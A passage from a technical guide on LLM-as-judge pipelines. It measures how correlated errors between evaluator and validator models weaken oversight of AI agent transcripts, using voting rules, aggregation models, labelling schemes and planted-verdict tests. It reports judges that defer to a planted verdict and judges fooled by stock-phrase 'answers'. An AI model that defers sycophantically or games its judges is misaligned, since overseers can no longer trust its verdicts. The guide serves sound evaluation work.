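| RewardBench | 99.5% | 92.7% | 95.5% | 1.99 |

On MNLI, the panel fell 22 points short of independent voting and did no better than its best member, Qwen3-32B. On the other three datasets, the best member beat the panel. Identifying the best member requires reference labels, so the comparison favours it somewhat. But a team that has tested its candidates on labelled transcripts knows which did best, and adding weaker judges with similar errors may make the team's verdicts worse. Removing any one of six judges from Kohli's panel raised its accuracy on MNLI.

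All nine judges agreed on 319 of the MNLI items and were right on 90.9% of them. If the judges had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02% of such items, not 9.1%. Unanimous verdicts were still more reliable than split verdicts, where the majority was right only 63.1% of the time.

Kohli also estimated the effective number of independent judges in panels of people, by drawing ten human labels at random for each item. The estimates ranged from 4.0 to 5.8, about twice those for the models. The comparison favours people, though, because the majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer.

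Kohli drew a third of the items from those on which people disagreed most. All nine models were wrong on 51 MNLI items, and 36 of these came from that third. On 22 of the 51, no answer was chosen by even half the people. So some of the measured correlation probably comes from disagreement about what the words mean, but it can't all come from that. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still equivalent to only 2.67 independent judges, and RewardBench, which has definite answers, gave the lowest figure. The more recent judges of agent transcripts in the previous section had an error correlation of roughly 0.2, which would make nine of them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges.

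A larger panel doesn't solve the problem. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) ran 32 models on the same three sentence datasets and found an effective number of 1.97 to 2.23. When they measured how closely the panel reproduced the full spread of human answers, instead of whether each judge matched the most common answer, the same panels were worth 2.3 to 3.8 people, so an effective number is meaningful only for a stated kind of error.

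Changing which models were on the panel helped more than adding models. Li, Yu and Li started with the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two. In every case they found a panel that was more diverse and more accurate, by 0.1 to 1.1 points. They removed models ranked among the six most accurate and added models ranked 15th or lower. The gain came from removing strong models that duplicated each other. They searched many panels for the best one, so the improvement may be smaller on new items.

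### When agreement between models is good evidence

Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, reports much better results from consensus in picking a correct solution from 12 candidates written by one model. A panel of models from different developers solved each problem without seeing the candidates or one another's work, and the panel's most common answer determined which candidate was chosen. On 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, this method picked a correct solution 17 times, every time the candidates included one. Taking the most common answer among the 12 candidates succeeded 11 times, and having a model score its own candidates succeeded 9 times.

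The models' errors were at least as correlated as those of Kohli's judges. Their mean correlation was 0.47, so by the formula the four models were equivalent to only 1.7 independent judges. Consensus still worked because a hard competition problem has many possible wrong answers, and models that fail on it usually give different ones. The formula does not account for this because it only measures whether two models are both wrong.

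The advantage shrinks when the models give the same wrong answers. When all four models agreed, they were right 99.5% of the time on MATH-500, which contains mathematics problems. On GPQA, which contains graduate science questions, their accuracy when they agreed fell to 76.9% because they often shared a misconception, such as reporting a quantity in the usual textbook unit when the question needed another. On MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options, it was 70.2%. Liu also found that when one model is much stronger than the others, the panel's vote does not beat that model's own answers.

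Pass/fail verdicts lack the property that made Liu's method work, because two judges who are both wrong always give the same verdict. A team can partly restore this property by asking validators for more than a verdict. For a customer-service transcript, each validator could read the customer's request and the policy, list the records the agent should have changed, and compare that list with what the agent did. Validators that misread the policy in different ways would then produce different lists, although a misreading they all shared would still produce matching ones.

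### Majority vote and minority veto

Majority vote treats a miss and a false alarm alike. A minority veto fails an output if at least a set number of judges fail it, even if most pass it. The table applies both rules to the running example. For the correlated columns, we assume that all judges adopt one judge's verdict on a random half of the transcripts and err independently on the other half, which gives an error correlation of 0.5.

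| Rule | Misses, independent | False alarms, independent | Misses, correlated | False alarms, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Majority of three | 21 | 6 | 30 | 23 |
| Majority of nine | 4 | 0 | 22 | 20 |
| Veto by any one of three | 2 | 114 | 21 | 77 |

When judges' errors are correlated, adding six judges to a majority vote prevents only 8 misses. Letting any one of three judges veto a transcript catches more bad transcripts than a majority vote of the same three, but it wrongly fails more than three times as many good ones.

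That price is easier to accept if a veto only sends the transcript to the adjudicator. In the correlated case she would receive about 256 transcripts, of which 179 would be bad. If the veto were the final verdict, the pipeline would make 98 errors, more than one judge makes alone. (A team can also call a third judge only when two disagree, which the section on settling disagreements covers.)

A veto is most useful when judges rarely fail anything. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) asked 14 language models to write feedback on 366 incorrect Python programs by high school students. All 14 then judged whether each piece was valid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5% of it invalid. Most judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught under 25% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most, 53.5%, but also rejected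 16.2% of the valid feedback.

The jury theorem also requires each judge to be right more than half the time, and a judge that catches under 25% of invalid outputs fails that condition on those outputs. Adding more such judges, even independent ones, would make the majority more likely to be wrong about them. In the study, majority vote caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Rejecting feedback whenever at least 4 of the 14 judges rejected it caught 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback.

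The remaining 4.5% were false alarms, and there are many of them because most of the feedback was valid. At those rates, the veto would correctly reject about 140 of the 453 invalid pieces and wrongly reject about 250 of the 5,520 valid ones, so nearly two in three rejections would be mistakes. No voting rule could have caught all the invalid feedback, because more than a quarter of it got past all 14 judges. If each judge had independently caught 25% of it, only about 2% would have got past them all.

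Jain and colleagues mainly wanted to estimate what share of each model's feedback was valid. The veto's estimates were off by at most 2.8 percentage points, compared with 4.8 for majority vote. Part of this accuracy came from misses and false alarms cancelling out. The veto was also less sensitive to missing verdicts. Before the researchers repaired the data, 9.7% of verdicts were missing or unreadable. Majority vote needed eight judges to accept a piece of feedback, so each missing verdict in effect counted as a rejection, and the method's largest error on the unrepaired data was 14.8 points.

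To do better, they used the human labels to correct for each judge's bias. If a share g of a model's outputs is valid, and a judge accepts a share a of valid outputs and a share b of invalid ones, the judge's pass rate is

pass rate = g·a + (1−g)·b, so g = (pass rate − b) / (a − b)

The evaluator in the running example accepts 95% of good transcripts and 20% of bad ones. If it passed 65% of a new agent's transcripts, the corrected estimate of the share that are good would be (0.65 − 0.20) / (0.95 − 0.20), or 60%. Jain and colleagues fitted this equation to all 14 judges and all 14 models at once. With no human labels, the largest error was 15.8 points. Labels for one model's feedback reduced that error to match the best voting rule's, and labels for five models' feedback reduced it to 1.2 points.

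The improvement from 2.8 to 1.2 may be partly an artefact, because 2.8 was the largest error across all six labelled sets, while each test of the fitted method used only the one set left after fitting on the other five. The method also assumes that a judge's error rates stay the same across subject systems, which wasn't true of the customer-service judges in the previous section. And it corrects only the overall rate, so the team can't use it to identify which transcripts are bad.

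### Weighting judges by estimated accuracy

Majority vote gives a poor judge as much influence as a good one. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates each judge's error rates without reference labels and weights the verdicts accordingly. It has four steps:

1. Take the majority verdict on each item as a provisional answer.
2. Estimate each judge's miss and false-alarm rates by comparing its verdicts with the provisional answers.
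3. Use these rates to calculate the probability that each item should fail, and make those probabilities the new provisional answers.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

The calculation in step 3 assumes that the judges' errors are independent. In the running example, a judge fails 80% of bad transcripts and 5% of good ones, so each fail multiplies the odds of a bad transcript by 16 and each pass divides them by 4.75. The odds start at 1 to 4, because 200 transcripts are bad and 800 are good. Two fails and one pass therefore give odds of about 13 to 1, a probability of 93%.

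If one of the two failing judges merely copies the other, their verdicts should count as one fail against one pass. The probability is then 46%, and the transcript should pass, so counting the copied fail as separate evidence changes the verdict. The next table applies the same weights to the panel with an error correlation of 0.5.

| Judges that fail the transcript | Transcripts | Share that are bad | Share estimated under independence |
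|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 151 | 87% | 99.9% |
| 2 of 3 | 41 | 93% | 93% |
| 1 of 3 | 64 | 15% | 15% |
| None | 744 | 2.8% | 0.2% |

The weights overstate the reliability of unanimous verdicts. In this panel a unanimous fail is less reliable than a two-to-one fail, because the judges often agree only by sharing one verdict. A team that trusted the estimate would expect 1 or 2 bad transcripts among the 744 unanimous passes, but there would be 21.

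When the judges are equally accurate, as here, the method gives the same verdicts as majority vote, including the 23 false alarms. A team can change the trade-off by lowering the probability threshold for failing a transcript. At any threshold below 15%, one judge's fail verdict is enough to fail the transcript, so the rule becomes a veto with 77 false alarms.

Step 2 can also go wrong because the method's only evidence about the truth is the judges' agreement, so a group of judges that make the same mistakes will look accurate and gain weight. On Kohli's datasets, the method ranged from 1.3 points worse than majority vote to 0.8 better. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of combining 11 to 20 small models. In that comparison, the method beat majority vote on three datasets and lost on three, two of them by 15 points. Without reference labels, a team can't tell whether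 the method is doing better or worse than majority vote on its own data.

### Modelling the dependence

Some newer methods estimate the connections between judges along with their error rates. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, borrow a model from physics that describes how neighbouring magnets align. If Jⱼ is 1 when judge j votes to fail, then for each true label y the probability of a set of votes is proportional to

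exp( Σ hⱼ·Jⱼ + Σ Wⱼₖ·Jⱼ·Jₖ )

where the second sum covers every pair of judges. The number hⱼ describes how readily judge j fails an output of that kind. A positive Wⱼₖ means that judges j and k fail outputs together more often than their separate tendencies would suggest. If the W values are the same for good and bad outputs, the best rule is still a weighted vote, with weights that allow for redundant judges. If they differ, the pattern of agreement is itself evidence about the true label.

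Balasubramanian and colleagues tested this by having six judges decide whether a passage answers a question, whether a comment is toxic, and whether a summary is accurate. They fitted the models to between 1,000 and 3,000 unlabeled items.

| Task | Majority vote | Weights assuming independence | Ising, same W values | Ising, different W values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 80% | 82% | 88% | 90% |
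| Toxicity | 69% | 72% | 77% | 79% |
| Summaries | 60% | 61% | 64% | 68% |

These are large gains, but the main comparison did not include the best single judge, which beat every method of combining votes on three of Kohli's four datasets. Kohli also tried weights based on the correlations between judges, fitted using reference labels. These weights raised accuracy by 1.4 points on RewardBench and lowered it by 2.5 points on AlphaNLI.

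Zhao and colleagues propose CARE, a method that looks for hidden factors that affect many judges at once. One factor should be the quality of the output, and others might be its length or style. CARE removes the influence of the others before it combines the scores. On each of six datasets where judges rated outputs on a scale, it had the lowest error, up to 26.8% below majority vote. On each of six where they classified outputs or chose between them, the version designed for such data beat majority vote. CARE was also less easily fooled by "answers" that were only a punctuation mark or a stock phrase such as "Thought process:". It accepted them between 0 and 50% of the time, while majority vote accepted them 44 to 67% of the time.

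To separate quality from the other factors, the method assumes by default that quality is whatever the judges' scores have most strongly in common. If every judge of the customer-service agent gave more weight to politeness than to the airline's policy, CARE would treat politeness as quality. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings as a safeguard when this assumption is doubtful.

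Both papers report mainly overall accuracy, so a team that adopts either method has to measure the method's false alarms itself. The accuracy gain from any method is also limited. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tested cascades, in which a cheap judge decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to an LLM. Even with the best possible confidence thresholds, chosen using the human labels, cascades beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points, partly because of the shared errors described in the previous section. The LLMs cost at least 16 times as much as the cheap judges, so a cascade is mainly a way to save money.

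A team with three judges and some reference labels may not need any of these models. Three pass/fail verdicts can form only eight patterns, so the team can measure the share of bad transcripts for each pattern and fail or escalate the patterns where it is too high. The team doesn't need to estimate the dependence between judges, because the counts already reflect it. If some patterns are too rare, the team can group transcripts by the number of fails, as in the table above. The labelled sample has to include transcripts that all three judges passed, because 21 of the 200 bad transcripts in the correlated example were passed by all three.

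## Measuring how independent the validator is

Published error correlations range from about 0.2 to almost 0.8, so a team can't use one of them for its own validator. An old measurement may not hold either, because a judge's error rates can change with the agent it judges, as *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) also warns. To measure independence, a team needs both judges' blind verdicts on the same transcripts and reference labels for a sample of them.

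### Labelling agreements as well as disagreements

Labeling only the cases where two judges disagree shows where one of them is wrong, but not where both overlooked the same mistake. *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (2025), a benchmark for travel assistants, used a meta-judge to check another judge's scores on 1,500 conversations. The meta-judge lowered 50 scores. The researchers inspected those 50, found that it had caught real errors, and took the small number as a sign that the first judge was "generally reliable". But any mistake that both judges overlooked would be among the other 1,450.

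*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) has a better design. A second judge re-examined 300 claims that the first had accepted, and agreed on 289. A clinical expert then assessed all 11 disputed claims and 89 chosen at random from the 289, without seeing either model's verdict.

Gun (2026), in *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, used this kind of sample to find errors that four models shared. The models read selected passages from 15,600 annual reports by American companies and recorded whether each company's debt agreements set a numerical limit, such as a maximum ratio of debt to earnings. All four gave the same answer for 89% of the reports. Two other models then read 420 reports in full, including many on which the four had agreed. About 5% of the reports with a unanimous "no" did contain a limit. The Dawid–Skene method,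 which used only the four models' answers, put the chance of such an error below 0.01%. All 16 missed limits in the sample resulted from inputs the models shared. In some cases the software had not selected the right passage, and in others the prompt had not asked for that type of clause.

A team can draw its sample as follows:

1. Sort the transcripts into four groups by the two verdicts: both pass, both fail, and the two kinds of disagreement.
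2. Choose transcripts at random within each group and record the fraction chosen.
3. Shuffle the chosen transcripts together and give them to labellers who see neither verdict.
4. Weight each label by the inverse of its group's fraction. If the team labels one in five of the transcripts that both judges passed, each of them counts as five.

Errors in the reference labels matter more here than in an ordinary accuracy test. When a labeller wrongly fails a good transcript, two judges that correctly passed it appear to have made the same mistake. In the running example, both judges correctly pass 722 transcripts if their errors are independent. If the labeller wrongly failed 1% of these, the team would count about 15 shared misses instead of 8. Gun had this problem in a second test, with twelve models and one reference model. On 11 documents in the sample, all twelve models gave the same answer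 and the reference model gave a different one. Gun read these documents and found that the reference model was wrong on seven, the twelve models were wrong on two, and two were unclear.

A second labeller should therefore check every apparent shared miss and a random sample of other transcripts, so that the corrections don't all favour the judges.

### Counting errors separately for good and bad transcripts

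The next table shows what the team would find in the running example if it labelled all 1,000 transcripts. The evaluator and the validator each miss 20% of the 200 bad transcripts and wrongly fail 5% of the 800 good ones.

| Evaluator | Validator | Bad, ρ = 0 | Good, ρ = 0 | Bad, ρ = 0.5 | Good, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | 8 | 722 | 24 | 741 |
| Pass | Fail | 32 | 38 | 16 | 19 |
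| Fail | Pass | 32 | 38 | 16 | 19 |
| Fail | Fail | 128 | 2 | 144 | 21 |

Four calculations on the bad transcripts give the main results. With the numbers from the column for ρ = 0.5:

- The evaluator's miss rate is (24 + 16) / 200, or 20%. The validator's is the same.
- The shared-miss rate is 24 / 200, or 12%. Independent errors would produce 20% × 20%, or 4%.
- The error correlation is the excess, 0.12 − 0.04, divided by 0.16 (the square root in the shared-miss formula), which is 0.5.
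- The validator exposes 16 of the evaluator's 40 misses, or 40%.

The same calculations on the good transcripts give the correlation between false alarms. The team should not combine the two groups, because that can create a correlation even where none exists within either group. In the example with independent errors, each judge is wrong on 8% of all transcripts, and both are wrong on 10 of the 1,000, compared with the 6.4 expected by chance. The combined correlation is 0.05, only because both judges err more often on bad transcripts than on good ones.

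*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to interpret ρ, the correlation between two judges' errors. If the judges are equally accurate, and the second copies the first on some fraction of cases and decides independently on the rest, ρ equals the fraction copied. A validator that copied the evaluator half the time would therefore produce a ρ of 0.5. But a ρ of 0.5 doesn't prove copying, since two judges with the same weaknesses can produce it without seeing each other's verdicts.

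If one judge is more accurate than the other, the correlation between their errors can't reach 1, because the weaker judge makes some errors that the better one doesn't. For example, if an evaluator misses 20% of bad transcripts and a validator misses 10%, their error correlation (ρ) can be at most 0.67. A ρ of 0.5 would then be three-quarters of the maximum, and the evaluator would share 80% of the validator's misses. Gorbett and colleagues therefore also report ρ as a fraction of its maximum. They also measure the share of the more accurate judge's errors that the other judge exposes, which averaged about 40% for the classifiers they trained on models' internal activations.

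### Why agreement is a poor measure

Many evaluations report only how often two judges agree, or Cohen's kappa. Kappa has the same formula as CAPA, the similarity measure in the section on choosing a model, but kappa's expected agreement is how often two judges would agree if their verdicts were unrelated. In the example, each judge fails 20% of transcripts, so unrelated verdicts would match 0.2² + 0.8² = 68% of the time.

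If the judges' errors are independent, they disagree on 140 of the 1,000 transcripts. Agreement is 86% and kappa is (0.86 − 0.68) / 0.32, or 0.56. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, they disagree on only 70 and kappa rises to 0.78. The validator with correlated errors lets through three times as many bad transcripts, even though its higher kappa makes it look more reliable by the usual standards of annotation research.

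A low kappa doesn't by itself show that a validator is independent, though. A validator that copies the evaluator's verdicts and then reverses 14% of them at random disagrees with the evaluator exactly as often as the independent validator does.

| Validator | Disagreement | Kappa | Evaluator's misses exposed | Validator right when the two disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 14% | 0.56 | 32 of 40 | 50% |
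| Error correlation of 0.5 | 7% | 0.78 | 16 of 40 | 50% |
| Copies, then reverses 14% at random | 14% | 0.62 | about 6 of 40 | 8% |

The last validator reverses the evaluator's verdicts at random. Because the evaluator is wrong on 8% of all transcripts, only 8% of this validator's disagreements are right. An adjudicator would soon notice that nearly all its objections were wrong. She would not notice anything odd about the validator with correlated errors, because its objections are right as often as the independent validator's, though it makes only half as many.

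The team can interpret the disagreement rate once it knows both judges' error rates. If their errors are independent, the judges should disagree on 32% of bad transcripts (2 × 20% × 80%), 9.5% of good ones, and 14% overall. A lower observed rate suggests that the errors are correlated. The expected rate depends on how many transcripts are bad, so the team must recalculate it when the subject system changes. If only 100 in 1,000 transcripts were bad, the same two judges should disagree on about 12%.

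Another weakness of chance-corrected coefficients such as kappa and Gwet's AC1 is that their adjustments for chance depend on the share of positive verdicts, so they can change even when models agree about as often as before. Gun changed a rule shared by all four models on whether to count debt agreements attached to a report as well as the report itself. The share of reports that each model flagged rose by 2.6 to 3.0 percentage points, while disagreement between any two models moved by no more than 0.3 points. Yet kappa rose for all six pairs of models, and AC1, which adjusts for chance differently, fell for all six.

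The clearest evidence on agreement comes from a study of grammar tests. Researchers test language models with minimal pairs, which are two sentences that differ in one grammatical respect, one meant to be acceptable and the other not. Someone has to check that native speakers agree with the test author about which is which. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (Tang and Qu, 2026) examines whether LLMs can do that checking, using 348 English pairs, each judged by about 20 people. For 19 pairs, at most half of the people preferred the sentence marked as acceptable, so a good validator should flag those labels as doubtful.

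The LLMs either chose the better sentence in each pair or rated every sentence separately. Tang and Qu compared each validator, and small panels of the human judges, with the remaining human judges.

| Validator | Agreement with the majority of people | Doubtful labels found | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 86.9% | 47% | 0.24 |
| Majority of five people | 93.4% | 44% | 0.37 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, choosing | 95.3% | 9% | 0.15 |
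| Gemini 3.8 Flash, rating | 90.1% | 39% | 0.25 |
| Majority of three LLMs, choosing | 94.9% | 11% | 0.16 |

The validator with the highest agreement found the fewest doubtful labels. Since about 95% of the labels were sound, a validator that approved all of them would have had almost the same agreement as Gemini while finding no problems. The best F1 score of any LLM was 0.25, which only matched one person's.

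These detection rates are rough because they are based on only 19 doubtful labels, and the planned comparison between the best LLM and three people was inconclusive. The LLMs did better on 1,693 pairs in Quebec French, where they found 38 to 46% of the doubtful labels by choosing between sentences, while one person found 50%.

The LLMs' false alarms also tended to fall on harder pairs. Tang and Qu gave the same pairs to ten smaller language models, the kind of subject system these tests are for. Across both languages, among the pairs that people considered sound, the ten models' accuracy was 18.9 percentage points lower on those that Gemini's ratings flagged than on the rest. Deleting every flagged pair raised the models' average accuracy by 5.6 points, while deleting the same number at random left it unchanged. A benchmark author who trusted this validator would have removed many valid questions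 that the subject systems got wrong. A team can check for this problem by testing whether its validator errs more often on tasks that are hard for the subject system.

### How many labels it takes

Shared misses are rare, so estimates of their rate are noisy. Suppose the true shared-miss rate is 12%, and the team wants to rule out the 4% that independent errors would produce. With 200 bad transcripts, the team should find about 24 shared misses, and the 95% confidence interval for the rate would run from about 8% to 17%. A sample that large would rule out 4% about 98% of the time. With 50 bad transcripts, the team would need to find at least six shared misses to rule out 4%, and it would do so only 56% of the time.

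Testing ρ directly is somewhat more sensitive because it accounts for how many misses each judge made in the sample. But an estimate of 0.5 from 50 bad transcripts would still have an interval from about 0.2 to 0.8. With 200 transcripts, the interval would be about 0.35 to 0.65.

Klein and colleagues recommend the bootstrap, which is the simplest way to calculate such an interval. The team draws 200 transcripts at random from its 200 bad ones, putting each back before drawing the next, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It calculates ρ for this sample and repeats the process several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. If the team sampled its groups at different rates, it should resample within each group and keep the weights.

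In simulations by Klein and colleagues, the interval for a closely related measure was still about 0.2 wide with 400 cases. They suggest using at least 1,000 cases and choosing tasks that the judges get right about 75% of the time. Kohli found that the estimated effective number of judges settled after about 200 items, but those judges were wrong on roughly a third of the items, so there were many errors to compare. A validator that misses 2% of bad transcripts would miss about four in 200, too few to estimate a correlation.

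Most of the labels should go to the transcripts that both judges passed, since every shared miss is among them. If ρ is 0.5, there are 765 such transcripts in the running example. A team that labelled one in five would expect to find about five bad ones and so estimate 25 shared misses, with an interval from roughly 8 to 57. That interval is too wide for the team to tell this validator from an independent one. Finding no bad transcripts is also weak evidence that there are none. Under a narrower definition of a limit, Gun's readers found none in one group of 120 reports with a unanimous "no", but up to 3% of the reports in that group might still have contained one.

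Signals such as classifier confidence can help a team choose which transcripts to label. Gorbett and colleagues took the claims that two classifiers had both accepted and ranked them by the confidence of the less confident classifier. Of the least certain tenth, 23% were false, compared with 10% of all the accepted claims. A team can sample low-confidence agreements more heavily as long as it weights the results and also samples the others, since confident agreements can still be wrong.

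### Separating hard cases from other causes

A positive error correlation may mean only that some transcripts are hard for every judge. In the first section's example, two judges shared 16 misses and had an error correlation (ρ) of 0.25 only because half of the bad transcripts were hard. Among the hard transcripts alone, ρ is zero.

In stratification, the team sorts transcripts into groups of similar difficulty and measures the correlation within each group. The team has to estimate difficulty from something other than the two judges' errors, or the result would be circular. For customer-service transcripts, it could use the type of request, the number of policy clauses involved, or whether human labellers disagreed.

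A permutation test combines the groups into one result. Within each group, a program shuffles the validator's hits and misses among the transcripts. This breaks any link with the evaluator's errors but keeps both judges' miss rates for that level of difficulty. The program then counts the shared misses across all groups, and repeats the process thousands of times. If the actual count is higher than nearly all the shuffled counts, the difficulty groups don't fully explain the overlap.

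Kohli did this with the nine judges described in the previous section, using three groups based on how much people disagreed about each item. The average error correlation was 0.39 in the real data and 0.06 in the shuffled data, and none of the 10,000 shuffles came close to 0.39. Difficulty, as Kohli measured it, therefore accounted for only a small part of the correlation. However, three groups are a coarse measure, and an item on which people agree may still be hard for a language model. With ten groups, difficulty explained about twice as much of the panel's shortfall in accuracy, but still only 13.5%.

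Judges can also share errors on cases that look easy. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tested whether three LLM judges repeated 84 errors that one cheap judge had made with high confidence. They did so in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected by chance. One explanation the paper considers is that the criterion's wording clearly supported one answer while the reference label gave another. If so, the remedy is to correct the criterion or the label, since changing the validator's model would not help.

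The 16 shared misses in the example get through whatever their cause, but the cause affects what the team should do next. If the correlation disappears within groups, the team could send the hard types of request straight to a person. If it remains, the team should look for something else the judges have in common, such as a prompt, a summary or a model family.

### Testing with a planted verdict

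The labelled sample shows only how far the judges' errors overlap. An experiment can show whether the validator has been following the evaluator. The team takes transcripts that already have a blind verdict from the validator and a reference label, and runs the validator on each twice more. One run repeats the blind setup, and the other adds a planted verdict, attributed to the evaluator, that contradicts the validator's blind verdict.

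The identical run is necessary because judges' verdicts can change even when the input doesn't, and some judges' verdicts change far more often than others'. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 changed at most 0.24% of its verdicts between identical runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 5 to 10%. The two judges in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) each changed about 14% of their verdicts when choosing between two answers, and on one question GPT-4.1-mini's verdict changed 56% of the time. A published flip rate of 15% could therefore mean strong deference in one judge and almost none in another.

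Suppose the validator's blind verdict was right on 100 of the transcripts. It changes 6 of these verdicts in the identical run and 21 with the planted verdict, so the planted verdict's effect is 15 percentage points. To check whether chance could explain this difference, the team can use McNemar's test, which considers only the transcripts on which the two runs gave different verdicts. If the validator was wrong on 17 of them only with the planted verdict, and on 2 only in the identical run, chance is a very unlikely explanation.

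The team should make the same subtraction separately for verdicts that were initially wrong, where ordinary variation can be much larger. If a validator's misses are completely random, at a rate of 20%, a second run on its 40 misses would correct about 32 of them even with no planted verdict. Without the control, the team would wrongly attribute those corrections to the evaluator's verdict.

*Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) separates changes this way, by whether the model's first answer was right and whether the opinion it then saw was right. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) also requires a matched control and a record of each change's direction. Across the eleven models it tested, the ranking when someone stated an opposing opinion was almost unrelated to the ranking when someone merely challenged the answer. Effects were several times larger on questions where a model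 was close to undecided. So the planted verdict should have the same wording and position as a real one in the team's pipeline, and the transcripts should be a fair sample of the pipeline's work.

The test is useful even for a validator that works blind and should never see the evaluator's verdict, because it shows how much harm a leak would do and how much the validator's second verdict, given after the reveal, is worth. A variation of the test can detect leaks. The team reverses some verdicts in the evaluator's stored records and runs the pipeline as usual, without adding the reversed verdicts to the validator's prompt. If the validator then changes more of its verdicts than it does between identical runs, and tends to change them towards the reversed ones, information is reaching it by a route the team has overlooked.

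### Testing with planted errors

A team with few real failures can create some by editing good transcripts so that they should fail. For example, it might change a refundable ticket to a non-refundable one in both the conversation and the database record, or remove the step in which the customer proves their identity. The team runs the evaluator on the edited transcripts and, since it already knows the correct verdicts, notes which ones the evaluator wrongly passes. The validator then judges all the edited transcripts blind, along with the originals.

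The important comparison is between the validator's detection rate on planted faults that the evaluator missed and its rate on those the evaluator caught. Suppose the evaluator missed 40 of 200 planted faults. A validator with independent errors and the same 20% miss rate would catch about 80% of each group. If the two sets of errors had a correlation of 0.5, the validator would catch 90% of the faults that the evaluator caught, but only 40% of those it missed. The validator's overall detection rate would be 80% in either case.

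Testing a validator on the original work as well as the faulty copies guards against one that detects faults by failing everything. In *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, a planted defect counts as caught only if the judge flags the altered step and does not flag the same step in its original form. By that measure, four LLM judges labelled at most about a third of the conceptual defects as errors. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) also pairs faulty runs by medical agents with correct versions of those runs. It separately reports how often judges miss the errors with the greatest potential for harm, which an average over all faults could hide.

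The edit must not make the fault easier to find than a natural one. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) made five versions of each of 720 correct solutions to mathematics problems, including an unedited one. One version replaced a number in the middle of the working but kept the correct final answer, so a judge that checked only the answer would miss the error. An edit to a customer-service transcript would be too easy to find if it left the agent's later messages inconsistent with the altered record.

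The main weakness of the method is that a team can plant only the faults it thinks of. Peng and colleagues reviewed several judges' mistakes and found two common kinds that make a good starting point: accepting partial evidence as if it met the whole requirement, and adding requirements that the criterion did not contain. To test for the first kind, the team might use a transcript in which the agent changes only one of the two flights a customer asked about. To test for the second, it needs good transcripts that look unusual, such as one in which the agent correctly skips an optional step. Even so, a high detection rate on planted faults doesn't guarantee the same rate on real ones, so the team should also test the validator on whatever real evaluator errors it has.

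### What contradictions reveal without labels

Reference labels are expensive, so several methods try to do without them. One compares each judge with the average of the others. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior*, did this with five LLMs that scored one another's explanations of how risky different types of merchant are. Compared with their peers, GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet seemed too harsh on their own work. But 26 experts from the payments industry scored the same explanations, and the LLM judges' scores averaged 0.46 points higher than theirs on a ten-point scale. The two models that had seemed too harsh were closest to the experts. Comparing the judges with each other could not have revealed a leniency that most of them shared.

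Gorbett and colleagues found a way to prove that some shared errors exist without knowing any true answers. They write claims in contradictory pairs, such as the claim that 61 is less than 72 and the claim that it is greater. Exactly one claim in each pair is true. Each judge considers the two claims separately. A judge that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, and if two judges both accept both, they have both accepted the same false claim. The share of pairs on which this happens is therefore a minimum for the shared-miss rate:

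share of pairs on which both judges accept both claims ≤ shared-miss rate

Suppose two judges consider 100 pairs and both accept the false claim in 10. In 6 of those, they both accept the true claim as well. The shared-miss rate is 10%, and the team can prove 6 percentage points of it without labels because accepting both claims is inconsistent. In the other 4 pairs, both judges accept the false claim and reject the true one, so their verdicts are consistent and look the same as correct answers.

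No amount of unlabelled data can reveal these consistent errors. Swapping the "true" and "false" labels on such a pair would turn a shared error into a shared success without changing the judges' verdicts. For the same reason, the only upper limit that unlabelled verdicts can place on the shared error rate is the rate at which both judges accept the same claim, which was usually far too high to be useful.

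The proportion of shared errors that the minimum captures depends on the judges. The models' written answers leaned heavily towards "yes", so they often accepted both claims, and the minimum accounted for 71 to 98% of their shared errors. Correcting for that tendency lowered the range to 30 to 78%. The range was 5 to 77% for classifiers trained on the models' internal activations, which had learned to treat the two claims as opposites. The minimum would be zero for a judge that never contradicts itself, however many errors it shared.

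To use this method on the customer-service agent, the team could ask each judge in separate calls whether the policy allowed the cancellation and whether it forbade it. If both judges said yes to both questions, the team would know that they had made the same mistake on one of them. But if both misread the policy as the evaluator did in the first section, they would say that it allowed the cancellation and did not forbid it, and the test would miss their mistake. The questions also have to be true opposites. If the policy didn't cover the cancellation, a judge could correctly answer no to both, and if the correct answer to both questions in a pair were yes, the test would treat a judge's correct answers as proof of a mistake.

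### Estimating error rates from agreement alone

If three judges make independent errors, each judge's error rates can be calculated from unlabelled verdicts. Three pass/fail verdicts can form eight patterns, which gives seven independent frequencies. There are also seven unknowns: the share of bad transcripts, and each judge's miss rate and false-alarm rate. The equations can then be solved exactly.

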